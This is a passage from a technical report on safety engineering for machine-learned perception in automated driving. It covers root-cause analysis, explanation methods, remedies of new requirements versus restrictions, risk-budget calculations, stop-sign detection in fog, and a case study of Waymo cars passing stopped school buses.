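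The root cause was that the original dataset had too few untreated cases and no labels that let testers score them separately. Its labels recorded a collapsed lung but not whether doctors had treated it, and a drain was an easy clue to the diagnosis. The dataset's size was not the root cause, because it already had 112,120 X-rays and more from the same hospitals would have repeated the pattern.

### Explanation methods as evidence of cause

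Many methods are designed to explain why a network gave a certain output, and engineers might use one to look for the root cause. Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS guidance document, then assessed whether the kind of output that each of six such methods produces could meet them.

| Method | What it produces | Meets | Partly meets | Fails |
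|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | A diagram of causes and effects, with estimated strengths | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | A path of influence from cause to effect | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that would have changed the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | A ranked list of input features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | The driving model's written reason for its action | 3 | 9 | 7 |
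| GradCAM | A heatmap of the image | 2 | 3 | 14 |

The low scores have a mathematical reason. SHAP and heatmaps show which features go together with an output. A causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed a feature and left everything else alone:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fog}) \quad \text{is not the same as} \quad P(\text{miss} \mid do(\text{fog}))$$

Confounders such as darker roads can distort the miss rate in foggy recordings, so it may differ from the miss rate if fog were added to scenes regardless of what else they contain. A ranked list can't provide the second rate, however well the program calculates the list.

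The criteria cover only the type of output, so a causal diagram with wrong arrows still scores well. Priyadershi and colleagues also assigned the scores themselves and chose a strict reading of "cause" in the standards, and they acknowledge that a looser reading would favour the causal methods less. Their pilot study, which used 1,996 real driving clips and seven disturbances such as fog, brightness and motion blur, shows why the quality of the output matters as well as its type. At a strict statistical threshold, the fitted causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the planned path, while a plain comparison of clips with and without each disturbance found an effect for all seven.

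SHAP was more useful for suggesting possible causes than its score indicates. In selected cases where the path changed but the written reasoning didn't, it ranked the real disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time. In one example, however, it ranked the true cause eighth. Engineers can reasonably use such a list, or heatmaps like those SEDE uses to group failures, to decide what to test next, but the evidence for a root cause should come from a test that changes one thing and measures the result.

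### When one network drives end to end

The pilot used a system in which one network turns camera images into a driving path. If a car using this system drives too fast in fog, the network may have failed to detect the car ahead, or it may have detected it and planned badly. If the system had a separate detector, engineers could check that detector's output. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues distinguish end-to-end designs that still produce intermediate results, such as detected objects and maps, from designs with no explicit perception step. Engineers can check the intermediate results in the first type, but only the path in the second.

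The tests for labels and sensors also change. If the network learns from recorded human driving, there may be no object labels to correct, and relabelling means judging whether the driver did the right thing. To compare the network with people, engineers must judge whether a person could drive safely from the recording, which is harder to measure than whether someone can spot a car.

The system's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why its output changed. Among disturbed clips with large changes to the path, the stated reasoning changed in only 48.4%. Priyadershi and colleagues also trained a program to identify the disturbance from the system's later signals. It was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common answer (30.8%). Engineers can still compare outputs on two computers, or with and without added fog, because these tests need only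 inputs and outputs. The tests can narrow down the class of root cause, but they can't locate the weakness inside the network.

### Several causes at once

One condition can harm a detector in several ways. *AegisBench* (2026) simulates low light for detectors that search for people in aerial images, and the share of people they found fell to zero. The simulation dims the image, adds noise and shifts the colours towards blue, so nobody yet knows which change is responsible. *AegisBench* suggests testing each change separately at the same average brightness. If noise is the cause, for instance, brightening the images won't solve the problem.

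Root causes can also depend on each other. Suppose a team tries correcting the labels and adding foggy images, first separately and then together, and gets these miss rates:

| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 30% | 27% |
| More foggy images | 26% | 14% |

Correcting the labels alone gains 3 points and adding images alone gains 4, but doing both gains 16, perhaps because the network learns little from the new images when many of the cars in them are unlabeled. A team that tested one change at a time might see little improvement from either, wrongly blame the sensor, and buy an unnecessary radar.

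"Not enough data" is an easy diagnosis to stop at, because almost any detector would improve with more. It is often correct, but it doesn't explain why the data were missing. One of Saeeda and colleagues' experts said that most datasets capture sunny conditions, and Saeeda and colleagues trace such imbalances to poor planning and a lack of requirements for variety. If foggy images are missing, the collection drives may all have taken place in summer, or a filter may have deleted foggy frames because it classed them as blurred. That filter would probably have removed frames with heavy rain and spray too, so the detector may have untested weaknesses in those conditions. If the team orders more foggy images but leaves the filter in place, the filter will delete many of the new ones as well.

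## Choosing between a new requirement and a restriction

If a team traces a stop-sign detector's misses in fog to a shortage of foggy training images, it can write a requirement for fog and improve the detector until it complies, restrict the function in fog, do both, or accept the remaining risk and record the reasons. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the remedies in ISO 21448 as better components, functional restrictions and other appropriate measures. After any change, the team has to reanalyse the design, since a remedy can introduce new weaknesses.

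### Comparing the options by total error rate

The total error rate depends on how often each condition occurs and how often the function fails in it:

$$\text{total error rate} = \sum_c P(c) \times P(\text{error} \mid c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of sign encounters under condition $c$. The conditions must not overlap and must together cover every encounter. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the same kind of sum over individual inputs to define a trained model's probability of failure.

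In this invented example, 1% of sign encounters happen in fog, and the detector misses 2% of signs in fog and 0.01% elsewhere. Retraining would cut the miss rate in fog to 0.5%. A runtime monitor could instead recognise 95% of foggy encounters and switch the function off in time.

| Option | Contribution of fog | Contribution of other conditions | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 0.0200% | 0.0099% | 0.0299% |
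| Retrain | 0.0050% | 0.0099% | 0.0149% |
| Restrict | 0.0010% | 0.0099% | 0.0109% |
| Retrain and restrict | 0.0003% | 0.0099% | 0.0102% |

The restriction alone gives a lower error rate than retraining alone, but drivers lose the function in 0.95% of encounters. If the monitor recognises a share $m$ of the fog, the misses that remain in fog are $(1-m) \times 0.02\%$. This equals the 0.005% left after retraining when $m$ is 75%, so with a worse monitor, retraining is both safer and more convenient. Doing both adds little here, because other conditions cause almost all of the remaining misses.

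The table overstates the benefits of both remedies. It assumes that no sign is missed once the function has switched off, although the driver who takes over may miss some. If drivers miss more than about 0.42% of signs in fog, the restriction loses its advantage over retraining. Retraining can also make the detector worse in clear weather. If the miss rate there rose from 0.01% to 0.02%, the overall miss rate would be 0.0248%, and retraining would lose most of its benefit. A detector that reacts more readily to faint shapes may also report more signs that don't exist, on every road and in all weather.

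### What favours each option

The error rate is only one consideration, and the others often pull in different directions.

| Consideration | Favours a new requirement | Favours a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Missing data, bad labels or a gap in the specification | A sensor that can't record enough |
| Frequency of the condition | Common, so avoiding it would make the function nearly useless | Rare |
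| Severity | Errors seldom hurt anyone while the team works on a fix | A single error can kill |
| Time to a fix | Weeks | A winter of data collection, or a new sensor |
| Detecting the condition | It appears without warning | The car can recognise it in time |
| Lost service | People would lose the function where they most want it | Few trips are affected |

When the root cause is a sensor, a stricter requirement may be impossible to meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method behind BMW's first car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. In one of its examples, which use simplified numbers, engineers consider letting the car change lanes by itself. They calculate the maximum acceptable rate of unsafe lane changes, judge that the planned sensors couldn't realistically achieve it, and drop lane changing from the product. For bad weather, Expósito Jiménez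 and colleagues suggest adding either a different type of sensor that copes better or an instrument that measures fog. The instrument would only indicate when the car should stop relying on its camera.

A restriction can often start before a fix is ready. A team that needs foggy images to retrain a detector may have to wait until autumn to record them. If the car can already recognise fog, the team can restrict the function in the meantime and lift the restriction once the retrained detector has passed its tests.

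In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a model that turns images into a driving path and a written reason for it. They counted a noise level as safe if the average path error rose by less than 15%. Across all situations combined, the highest safe noise strength was 50. Four of the six kinds of situation with enough data were still safe at 70, the highest strength tested, so a single restriction at 50 would needlessly stop service in those four between 50 and 70. Severity needs to be measured separately, because the situations in which a function fails least easily may be those in which its failures are worst.

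One of the four was stopping at signals. But when noise changed the model's written reason, 11.8% of the path changes at signals fell into the two largest of six size bands. The figure was 2.9% for lane keeping, which tolerated noise only up to 50. A team that considered only the noise level at which the model starts to fail would relax the restriction at signals, where the failures are largest.

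The evidence for relaxing the limit at signals is weak. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled their clips, the higher limit was supported in only 56% of the resamples for signals, compared with 97.5% for right turns. Their severity figures also measure only how far the path moved, so they don't show whether the car would have hit anything.

### Keeping the restriction narrow

The more closely a restriction fits the triggering condition, the less it reduces the function's availability. In another of the BMW examples, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. In the simulation, this scenario alone caused severe injuries at about seven times the rate at which human drivers cause them in all scenarios combined. The car's speed was the main factor, but the engineers rejected a lower top speed because it would have made the function available too seldom. Their fleet data showed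 that such vehicles were usually there because the next lane was congested. They therefore limited only how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, and chose the limit to keep the risk within the budget.

A restriction can also raise the standard that the rest of the function has to meet. BMW's acceptance criterion is that the car must injure fewer people than human drivers do under the same conditions. In an invented example, human drivers cause 10 severe injuries in 100 million hours, 2 of them in the 1 million hours with fog. If the developer excludes fog, the human rate falls by 19%, to 8 injuries in 99 million hours. The car has to beat this lower rate, so excluding its worst condition helps less than it seems to.

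### Combining a requirement with a restriction

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, the study of the motorway trajectory planner, assigns remedies to each triggering condition. Nobody has tested these remedies yet, but they show that one measure is seldom enough.

| Triggering condition | Restriction | Change to the planner | Requirement for the rest of the car |
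|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of grip on ice or water | No use below 4 °C (before: −20 °C) or on very slippery roads | Steer around small patches of water within the lane | Estimate the grip cautiously |
| Wild boar crossing the motorway | Only sections with a game fence | A defensive driving mode | None |
| Driver coming the wrong way | None | A special driving mode | Detect the situation and use a separate emergency planner |
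| Traffic jam in which drivers must make way for an ambulance | None | A mode for forming the gap | Detect the jam and request that mode |

Temperature and fencing are both proxies for the hazardous conditions themselves. A car can't predict that a boar is about to run onto the road, but a map can show in advance whether there is a fence. A proxy never matches the condition exactly. The temperature limit also rules out every cold day with a dry road, and it doesn't address spilled oil, which the study lists as another cause of lost grip. Wrong-way drivers can appear on any motorway, so there is no useful proxy for them and the study relies on requirements.

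Even a pure restriction creates a requirement. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that defining safety only within certain conditions isn't enough, because someone has to keep the vehicle inside them. In a driverless car, this falls to the car by default, and it may have to refuse to start a trip. A developer who rules out driving in fog because detecting signs in fog is too hard must therefore make the car able to detect fog.

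### Accepting the remaining risk

Some conditions are so rare that neither remedy is worthwhile. The BMW example is a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead of it in a traffic jam on a German motorway. The engineers assume one fallen tree on the motorways every five years, twice the number reported, and estimate that a given car will meet this situation $6 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour. They also assume that the car never reacts, that it always hits the tree, and that one collision in ten causes severe injury:

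$$6 \times 10^{-9} \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.1 = 6 \times 10^{-10} \text{ severe injuries per hour}$$

In the same example, human drivers cause $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ severe injuries per hour, 250 times as many, so the engineers accept the risk without any measure. This justification is sound because it holds even if the function fails every time. But 250 accepted risks of this size would use up the allowance, so the team has to keep a running total. The framework also doesn't let engineers accept a risk without a requirement if the risk comes from something the car does continuously, such as following the vehicle ahead, because such behavior makes up so much of the driving time.

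Expósito Jiménez and colleagues give a different reason for accepting a risk, the principle that it should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer may stop reducing the risk when further reduction is impossible or not worth the effort. But if the measures don't bring a scenario within the acceptance criterion, it still goes into the evaluation of the car's remaining risk. Effort alone is a weak reason to accept a risk when the developer could restrict the function instead. Switching it off in heavy snow, for example, is usually practicable, even if customers dislike it.

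### Reporting requirements that hold only in part

The people who train a detector often can't make this choice themselves, because they don't control the car's speed or its other sensors. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report shortfalls to the developers of the whole system, including any requirements that the AI system meets for only part of its input space. According to Hawkins, they must also document each known insufficiency and where in that space it occurs.

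In Hawkins's stop-sign example for the British Standards Institution, the detector's makers added artificial haze to images and found that the detector reached its required accuracy up to a haze strength of 0.5. That result is useful to them, but a car on the road can't measure the strength of artificial haze. The vehicle's developers can't act on the result until someone converts it into a quantity such as visibility in metres.

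Hawkins lists four ways a team can respond when verification turns up such a finding. It can refine the requirements, change the design, change the data, or renegotiate the wider system's requirements for the detector, for instance so that it has to work only up to a certain level of fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a restriction comes about through renegotiation. This option can be abused, because weakening a requirement immediately turns a failed test into a passed one, but the car becomes safer only if it stops relying on the detector in thicker fog.

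The reporting has to continue throughout development. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the same need in a simpler system, an AI function that estimates how much charge a car's battery holds. The paper calls for repeated feedback between the AI system and the safety concept of the system around it.

### Dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle

To judge whether retraining that cuts missed signs to 0.0149% is good enough, a team needs a limit for the detector. Someone has to derive that limit by dividing the acceptable risk for the whole car among its components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for taking the limit as given, and ISO 21448 for requiring the division but being vague about how to do it. The problem is smaller when a driver is supervising, because the driver can correct most errors. A manufacturer can then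 set a lenient limit for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, and test it on the road.

ISO 21448 does offer part of the method in an annex, which Betschinske and colleagues explain. It converts an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour:

$$\text{acceptable rate of behaviour} = \frac{\text{acceptable rate of harm}}{P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{not controlled}) \times P(\text{severe})}$$

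Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts one injury per 100 million kilometres from braking for no reason. Another vehicle is close behind in half of these cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 20% of the collisions injure someone. The product is 1%, so the car can brake for no reason at most once per million kilometres. Engineers can then split this rate into how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the car brakes for no reason when it does, as in the weighted sum.

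Betschinske and colleagues warn that if several hazardous behaviours cause the same kind of harm, their risks add up, so each can have only a share of the acceptable rate. They add that the probabilities may depend on the car, because an automated car influences the situations it gets into, so figures from an older model may no longer apply.

The BMW framework gives each hazardous scenario a budget. In the example of the partly blocked lane, a car meets the scenario once in 50 hours, always crashes if it doesn't react, and kills someone in one crash out of ten. With a budget of one death per billion hours, the highest acceptable probability of failing to react is

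$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. The engineers therefore use radar, camera and lidar as three separate channels, and the car brakes if any two of them request it. Each channel may then fail far more often than the whole car, so its limit is much easier to test. The budgets are provisional, and engineers can move risk between scenarios within limits, as long as the total stays acceptable. If a condition exceeds its budget, the team can therefore fix it, add a restriction, or lower the risk in other scenarios to compensate.

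The saving depends on the channels failing independently, but a triggering condition such as fog can impair the camera and the lidar together. The BMW engineers assume independence only in a first calculation and then analyse how the failures depend on each other. Patel and colleagues mention the "quantitative risk norm", another quantitative approach to hazard analysis for automated driving.

Pai carries the division down to a single image, using a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety analysis allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations. The component examines 12 images of each sign and confirms it if the detector finds it in at least 6, so it takes 7 misses to lose the sign. If $p$ is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the probability of losing the sign is

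$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches 0.02% when $p$ is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives 0.005% and leaves some margin. The derivation covers only missed signs, and Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until they also account for false detections.

Successive images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai also acknowledges, and triggering conditions make this a serious problem. Suppose that the detector misses 5% of images in clear weather and 30% in fog, and that fog is present in 1% of approaches. It misses 5.25% of images on average, well within the 10% limit. But in fog it misses 3.9% of signs, so the signs missed in fog alone make up 0.039% of all signs, almost twice what the safety analysis allows. The real figure could be higher, because this calculation still treats the misses within each foggy approach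 as independent.

Pai answers that engineers may use the simplified model to set the requirements but not to verify them. The component must also meet the original limit of 0.02% on realistic image sequences, and this detector would fail that test. The team could spot the problem earlier by giving fog its own limit. If the detector missed no more than 25% of images in fog, the same calculation would put the total at 0.014%, and the team would know how far retraining must lower the miss rate in fog to make a restriction unnecessary.

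## Writing a new requirement and checking that it works

A limit on missed signs in fog is useful only once engineers can train and test a detector against it. Hawkins's stop-sign example traces a requirement from the whole car down to the training images and back up to a test result. It illustrates the method with a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times, so its figures don't establish what is safe.

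### From missed signs to a single score

Engineers start with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to pass over that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. If one miss were acceptable and the car passed 500 signs, that chance would be 0.2%. They then work out how many detections the car needs before it reacts, and how far away it must start braking at top speed on a poor road. The limit of 95% of frames within 80 metres comes from these calculations.

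This wording has a gap because it counts frames instead of signs. If 20 signs each appeared in the same number of frames, a detector could meet the requirement by finding 19 of them in every frame where they appeared and never finding the twentieth. The car would still drive past 5% of stop signs, which is 25 times the 0.2% in the example.

Hawkins adds one requirement on false signs and another that the detector place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The first could mean either that more than 99% of frames must be free of false signs or that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. Two test teams could therefore disagree about whether the same detector passes.

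All three requirements then become one: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate this score, testers compare each box the detector draws with the true box around the sign. The report counts as correct if the area the boxes share is a large enough part of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Accepting less confident reports raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

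$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

Mean average precision is the average of this area over all kinds of sign, so for stop signs alone the two are the same.

A detector can score 0.90 without finding the required 95% of signs. Precision never exceeds 1, so the area under the precision-recall curve can't exceed the largest share of signs that the detector can find. A detector that finds 90% of signs and makes no false reports scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the requirement allows. The missing 10% could include every sign in thick fog. A detector that finds every sign also scores 0.90 if one in ten of its reports is false at every confidence threshold. The score therefore doesn't show whether a detector's errors would make a car run stop signs or brake for signs that aren't there.

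A test based on overlap can also miss errors of position. Suppose the car judges a sign's distance by its apparent size, and the detector draws a box 10% too wide and 10% too tall. The overlap with the correct box is 1/1.21, or 83%, which many tests would accept. But at 80 metres, the car would place the sign about 7 metres too close.

Hawkins acknowledges that someone has to justify the 0.90 by showing how it relates to the three original requirements, but the example doesn't include that calculation. It is safer to test each requirement separately at the confidence level the car will use, and to use the combined score only to compare candidate models.

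### Data for every combination of conditions

A further requirement extends the score of 0.90 to a list of conditions:

- rain and fog, each at four levels from none to high
- glare, either absent or from one of three angles
- normal, bright or dark surroundings
- a sign that is fully visible, 10% hidden or 50% hidden
- a sign with no damage, minor damage or severe damage

Hawkins derives five dataset requirements and checks them against about 52,000 images from German roads, for a car meant for the United Kingdom.

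| Dataset requirement | How the example meets it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Glare may look different through another lens |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removes images of other signs | The backgrounds are still German |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Training for annotators and random checks | Annotators have to guess where a hidden edge lies |
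| Equal numbers of each kind of sign | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer speed-limit signs | The detector can't tell the wildlife warnings apart |
| Data for every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain | The images may not resemble real rain |

The last requirement is very hard to meet. The list gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 kinds of sign, an even split of the images would leave about 1,200 stop signs, fewer than one per combination. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, which excludes some, such as strong glare in thick fog, but several images of each remaining one would still take far more data. If the requirement covered only pairs of conditions, as the simulation plan for the trajectory planner does, there would be 183 pairs, and the same images could supply at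 least 75 examples of each on average. It would not, however, ensure coverage of three-way combinations.

Hawkins fills gaps in the image data with simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and has people check a random sample of the results. Synthetic images can help in training, as SEDE's gains on real photographs suggest. They are weaker evidence in testing, especially if the same software produces both the training and the test images, because the detector can then learn that software's quirks. A team short of real images should therefore keep most of them for testing.

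### The haze test

People who had no part in developing the detector assemble the test images. They include more images at the extremes of each range, and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. In the haze test, the detector had to maintain a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

A rough calculation converts that strength into visibility on a road. Suppose that haze of strength $h$ replaces a share $h$ of the light from the sign with grey. Visibility $V$ is roughly the distance at which 5% of a beam of light still gets through, so a sign at distance $d$ has a haze strength of

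$$h = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

At 80 metres, a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, which is light fog. A visibility of 100 metres corresponds to a strength of 0.91. In this denser fog, the model would keep its score only within about 23 metres of the sign, but the requirement is detection from 80 metres.

The example doesn't define "low", "medium" and "high" fog in metres, so nobody can tell from the haze result whether the detector meets its requirement. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good as a competent human driver in fog. The haze test doesn't show this, because it compares the detector with a fixed score rather than with people looking at the same images.

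A fog requirement that avoids these problems might read: "With visibility between 100 and 200 metres, the detector shall find the stop sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres, on at least 99% of approaches, at the confidence level used in the car." It uses a quantity that the car can measure, and it counts approaches, so a high average across frames can't make up for a few completely missed signs. To support this requirement, the team would need at least 299 separate foggy approaches without a failure, by the formula for error-free tests.

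### Requirements for recognising the permitted area

Engineers can also derive requirements from a hazard instead of an error rate. At the chip maker Qualcomm, Abbaspour and colleagues did this for the hands-off driving feature that received different risk ratings under the two standards. The danger is that a car on an ordinary road beside a motorway locates itself on the motorway and invites the driver to let go of the wheel. The derivation has five steps:

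1. **State the requirement for the whole system.** The car must use different kinds of sensing to confirm that it is inside the permitted area.
2. **Apply general properties of safe AI.** For example, a satellite-positioning error of 5 metres may reduce accuracy by less than 1%. The software must classify the location correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours.
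3. **Analyse the hazard.** At least five times a second, the software calculates its confidence that the car is inside the area. If this falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which alerts the driver and slows the car in a controlled way.
4. **Address known weaknesses.** The software checks the sensors' calibration every ten minutes. If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 km/h or less.
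5. **Add measures inside and outside the car.** The system relies less on a sensor that stops delivering data, and it doesn't operate fully with a map more than a day old unless an offline copy confirms the area.

Abbaspour and colleagues offer these figures as a proof of concept, not as measurements, and some are inconsistent. Five classifications a second make 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of those to be false, but the same requirement allows only one. Slowing to 10 km/h on a motorway could also cause the kind of collision the feature is meant to prevent. A real team would have to check whether the new requirements create hazards of their own.

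If the score were an accurate probability, a threshold of 0.80 would let the car continue with a one in five chance of being outside the permitted area. Many networks give scores that are not accurate probabilities, so engineers have to measure how often the car is outside the area at each score. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a loop in which engineers measure the risk in extensive tests, compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and raise the threshold to 0.85 if the risk is too high. A higher threshold would also interrupt more drivers who are safely on the motorway.

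### After retraining

After retraining a detector to meet a new requirement, the team has to show that the triggering condition no longer causes the problem and that nothing else has become worse.

For the final test, the team needs new recordings of the condition, ideally made in other places and on other days. It can't use the images that revealed the weakness or those that developers used to choose between versions.

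It then runs regression tests, which compare the old and new versions on everything the old one could do. Suppose the new detector corrects 60 errors in a large test set and introduces 40. It makes fewer errors overall, but if 30 of the new errors involve signs at dusk, retraining has probably created another triggering condition. Engineers should compare the versions image by image, as they do for two computers, and set a separate limit for each important condition. They should also repeat the tests for every weakness they fixed earlier, since a later change can bring one back.

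Finally, the team records how the condition, requirement, data and result belong together. For the foggy stop signs, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Fog with visibility of 100 to 200 metres |
| Root cause | Too few foggy training images |
| AI safety requirement | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, on 99% of approaches |
| Dataset requirement | 4,000 images of stop signs in such fog, from at least 50 drives |
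| Test | 299 fresh approaches in real fog, plus the regression tests |
| Result | Outcome for each approach, with the versions of the detector and the data |

This traceability is most useful when something changes. If the team later finds bad labels in 20 of the foggy drives, it can see which requirement and which test result are now in doubt. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires two-way traceability between AI safety requirements and dataset requirements, and any modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to the road.

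### Waymo and the school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front and along the other side while children were getting off. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October.

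Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long included a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

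Regression tests should catch this kind of side effect. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the harmful change came from a different part of the software. A test in which the car had to wait for a stopped bus with other priority vehicles nearby might have revealed the conflict before release.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. In December Waymo filed a recall to formally register the update, which the cars already had. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

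The violations continued. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the Austin total was 24.

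One of these incidents had a cause other than the recalled fault. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators. In Austin on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

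Other causes may have existed before the update. Atlanta's schools had counted six violations since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so some may predate the August release. Waymo's safety chief told the Senate in early 2026 that the company was collecting data on different lighting patterns with the Austin district, according to Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026). This suggests, but does not prove, that Waymo also wanted its cars to recognise the buses' signals better.

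On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, and the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

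The update may still have reduced the rate of violations, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while the query came almost a year later. If that year contained 36 school weeks, most of the violations could have come after the update even if the weekly rate had fallen by two thirds. To calculate the change, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met school buses in each period.

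### Whether fixes for single conditions generalise

A serious objection to this way of working is that roads produce an endless variety of conditions, so a developer who fixes them one at a time may never catch up. The school buses seem to support this objection. Waymo knew the condition, found a root cause and changed the software, and its cars still passed stopped buses. Something similar happened with its freeway driving. NHTSA (2026) published a recall over construction zones that Waymo remedied in June, and The Straits Times, in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), reported another over closed lanes in November.

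One condition can expose several weaknesses, and fixing one of them shouldn't be expected to remove the rest. The November update addressed a conflict between two driving rules, but it could not correct a remote assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer. If the team writes a requirement that covers only the cause it has just found, such as "do not move off to clear the path of a school bus", the car can meet the requirement and still put children in danger. A broader requirement would keep the car stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its stop arm, regardless of why the car might otherwise move. Testers could then vary the type of bus and the surrounding traffic, and have a remote assistant deliberately give the wrong answer.

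A broad requirement lets the team measure whether the fix generalises, though it doesn't guarantee that it will. Engineers can leave one type of bus or one city out of development, then check whether the car behaves correctly in the case they left out. The tests also have to be large enough. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, which a four-hour session in a car park can't provide. A car park may also lack the traffic that led the software to classify the car as being in the way.

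The objection remains strong for causes that nobody has thought of, because no team can write tests for all of them. For those, a restriction has an advantage over a fix because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause. In November 2025 the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The pause would have prevented most encounters with school buses, including the one at about 7:55 a.m. that involved the remote assistant's mistake.

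## Restricting the function under specific conditions

A car needed only a clock to apply the pause that the Austin school district asked for. A restriction that applies in fog requires the car to recognise fog, and that recognition can also fail. Generally, a car needs more information at run time to apply a milder restriction.

### From lower speed to withdrawal

| Restriction, from mild to severe | Example | What must be known at run time |
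|---|---|---|
| Lower speed or longer gaps | Slow down in fog | How far ahead the detector still works |
| Rejecting uncertain outputs | Refuse to grade a blurred medical image | How likely this particular output is to be wrong |
| Handing over to a person or another channel | Ask the driver to steer | That the condition is near, and that the person or channel can cope with it |
| Barring places or times | Avoid a road during roadworks | Position, time and an up-to-date map or schedule |
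| Withdrawing the function | No motorway driving at all | Only that the order to stop has arrived |

A lower speed works when the detector still finds objects but finds them later. The car must be able to stop within the distance $d$ that the detector covers. With a reaction time $t$ and braking $a$, the highest safe speed towards a stationary object is

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

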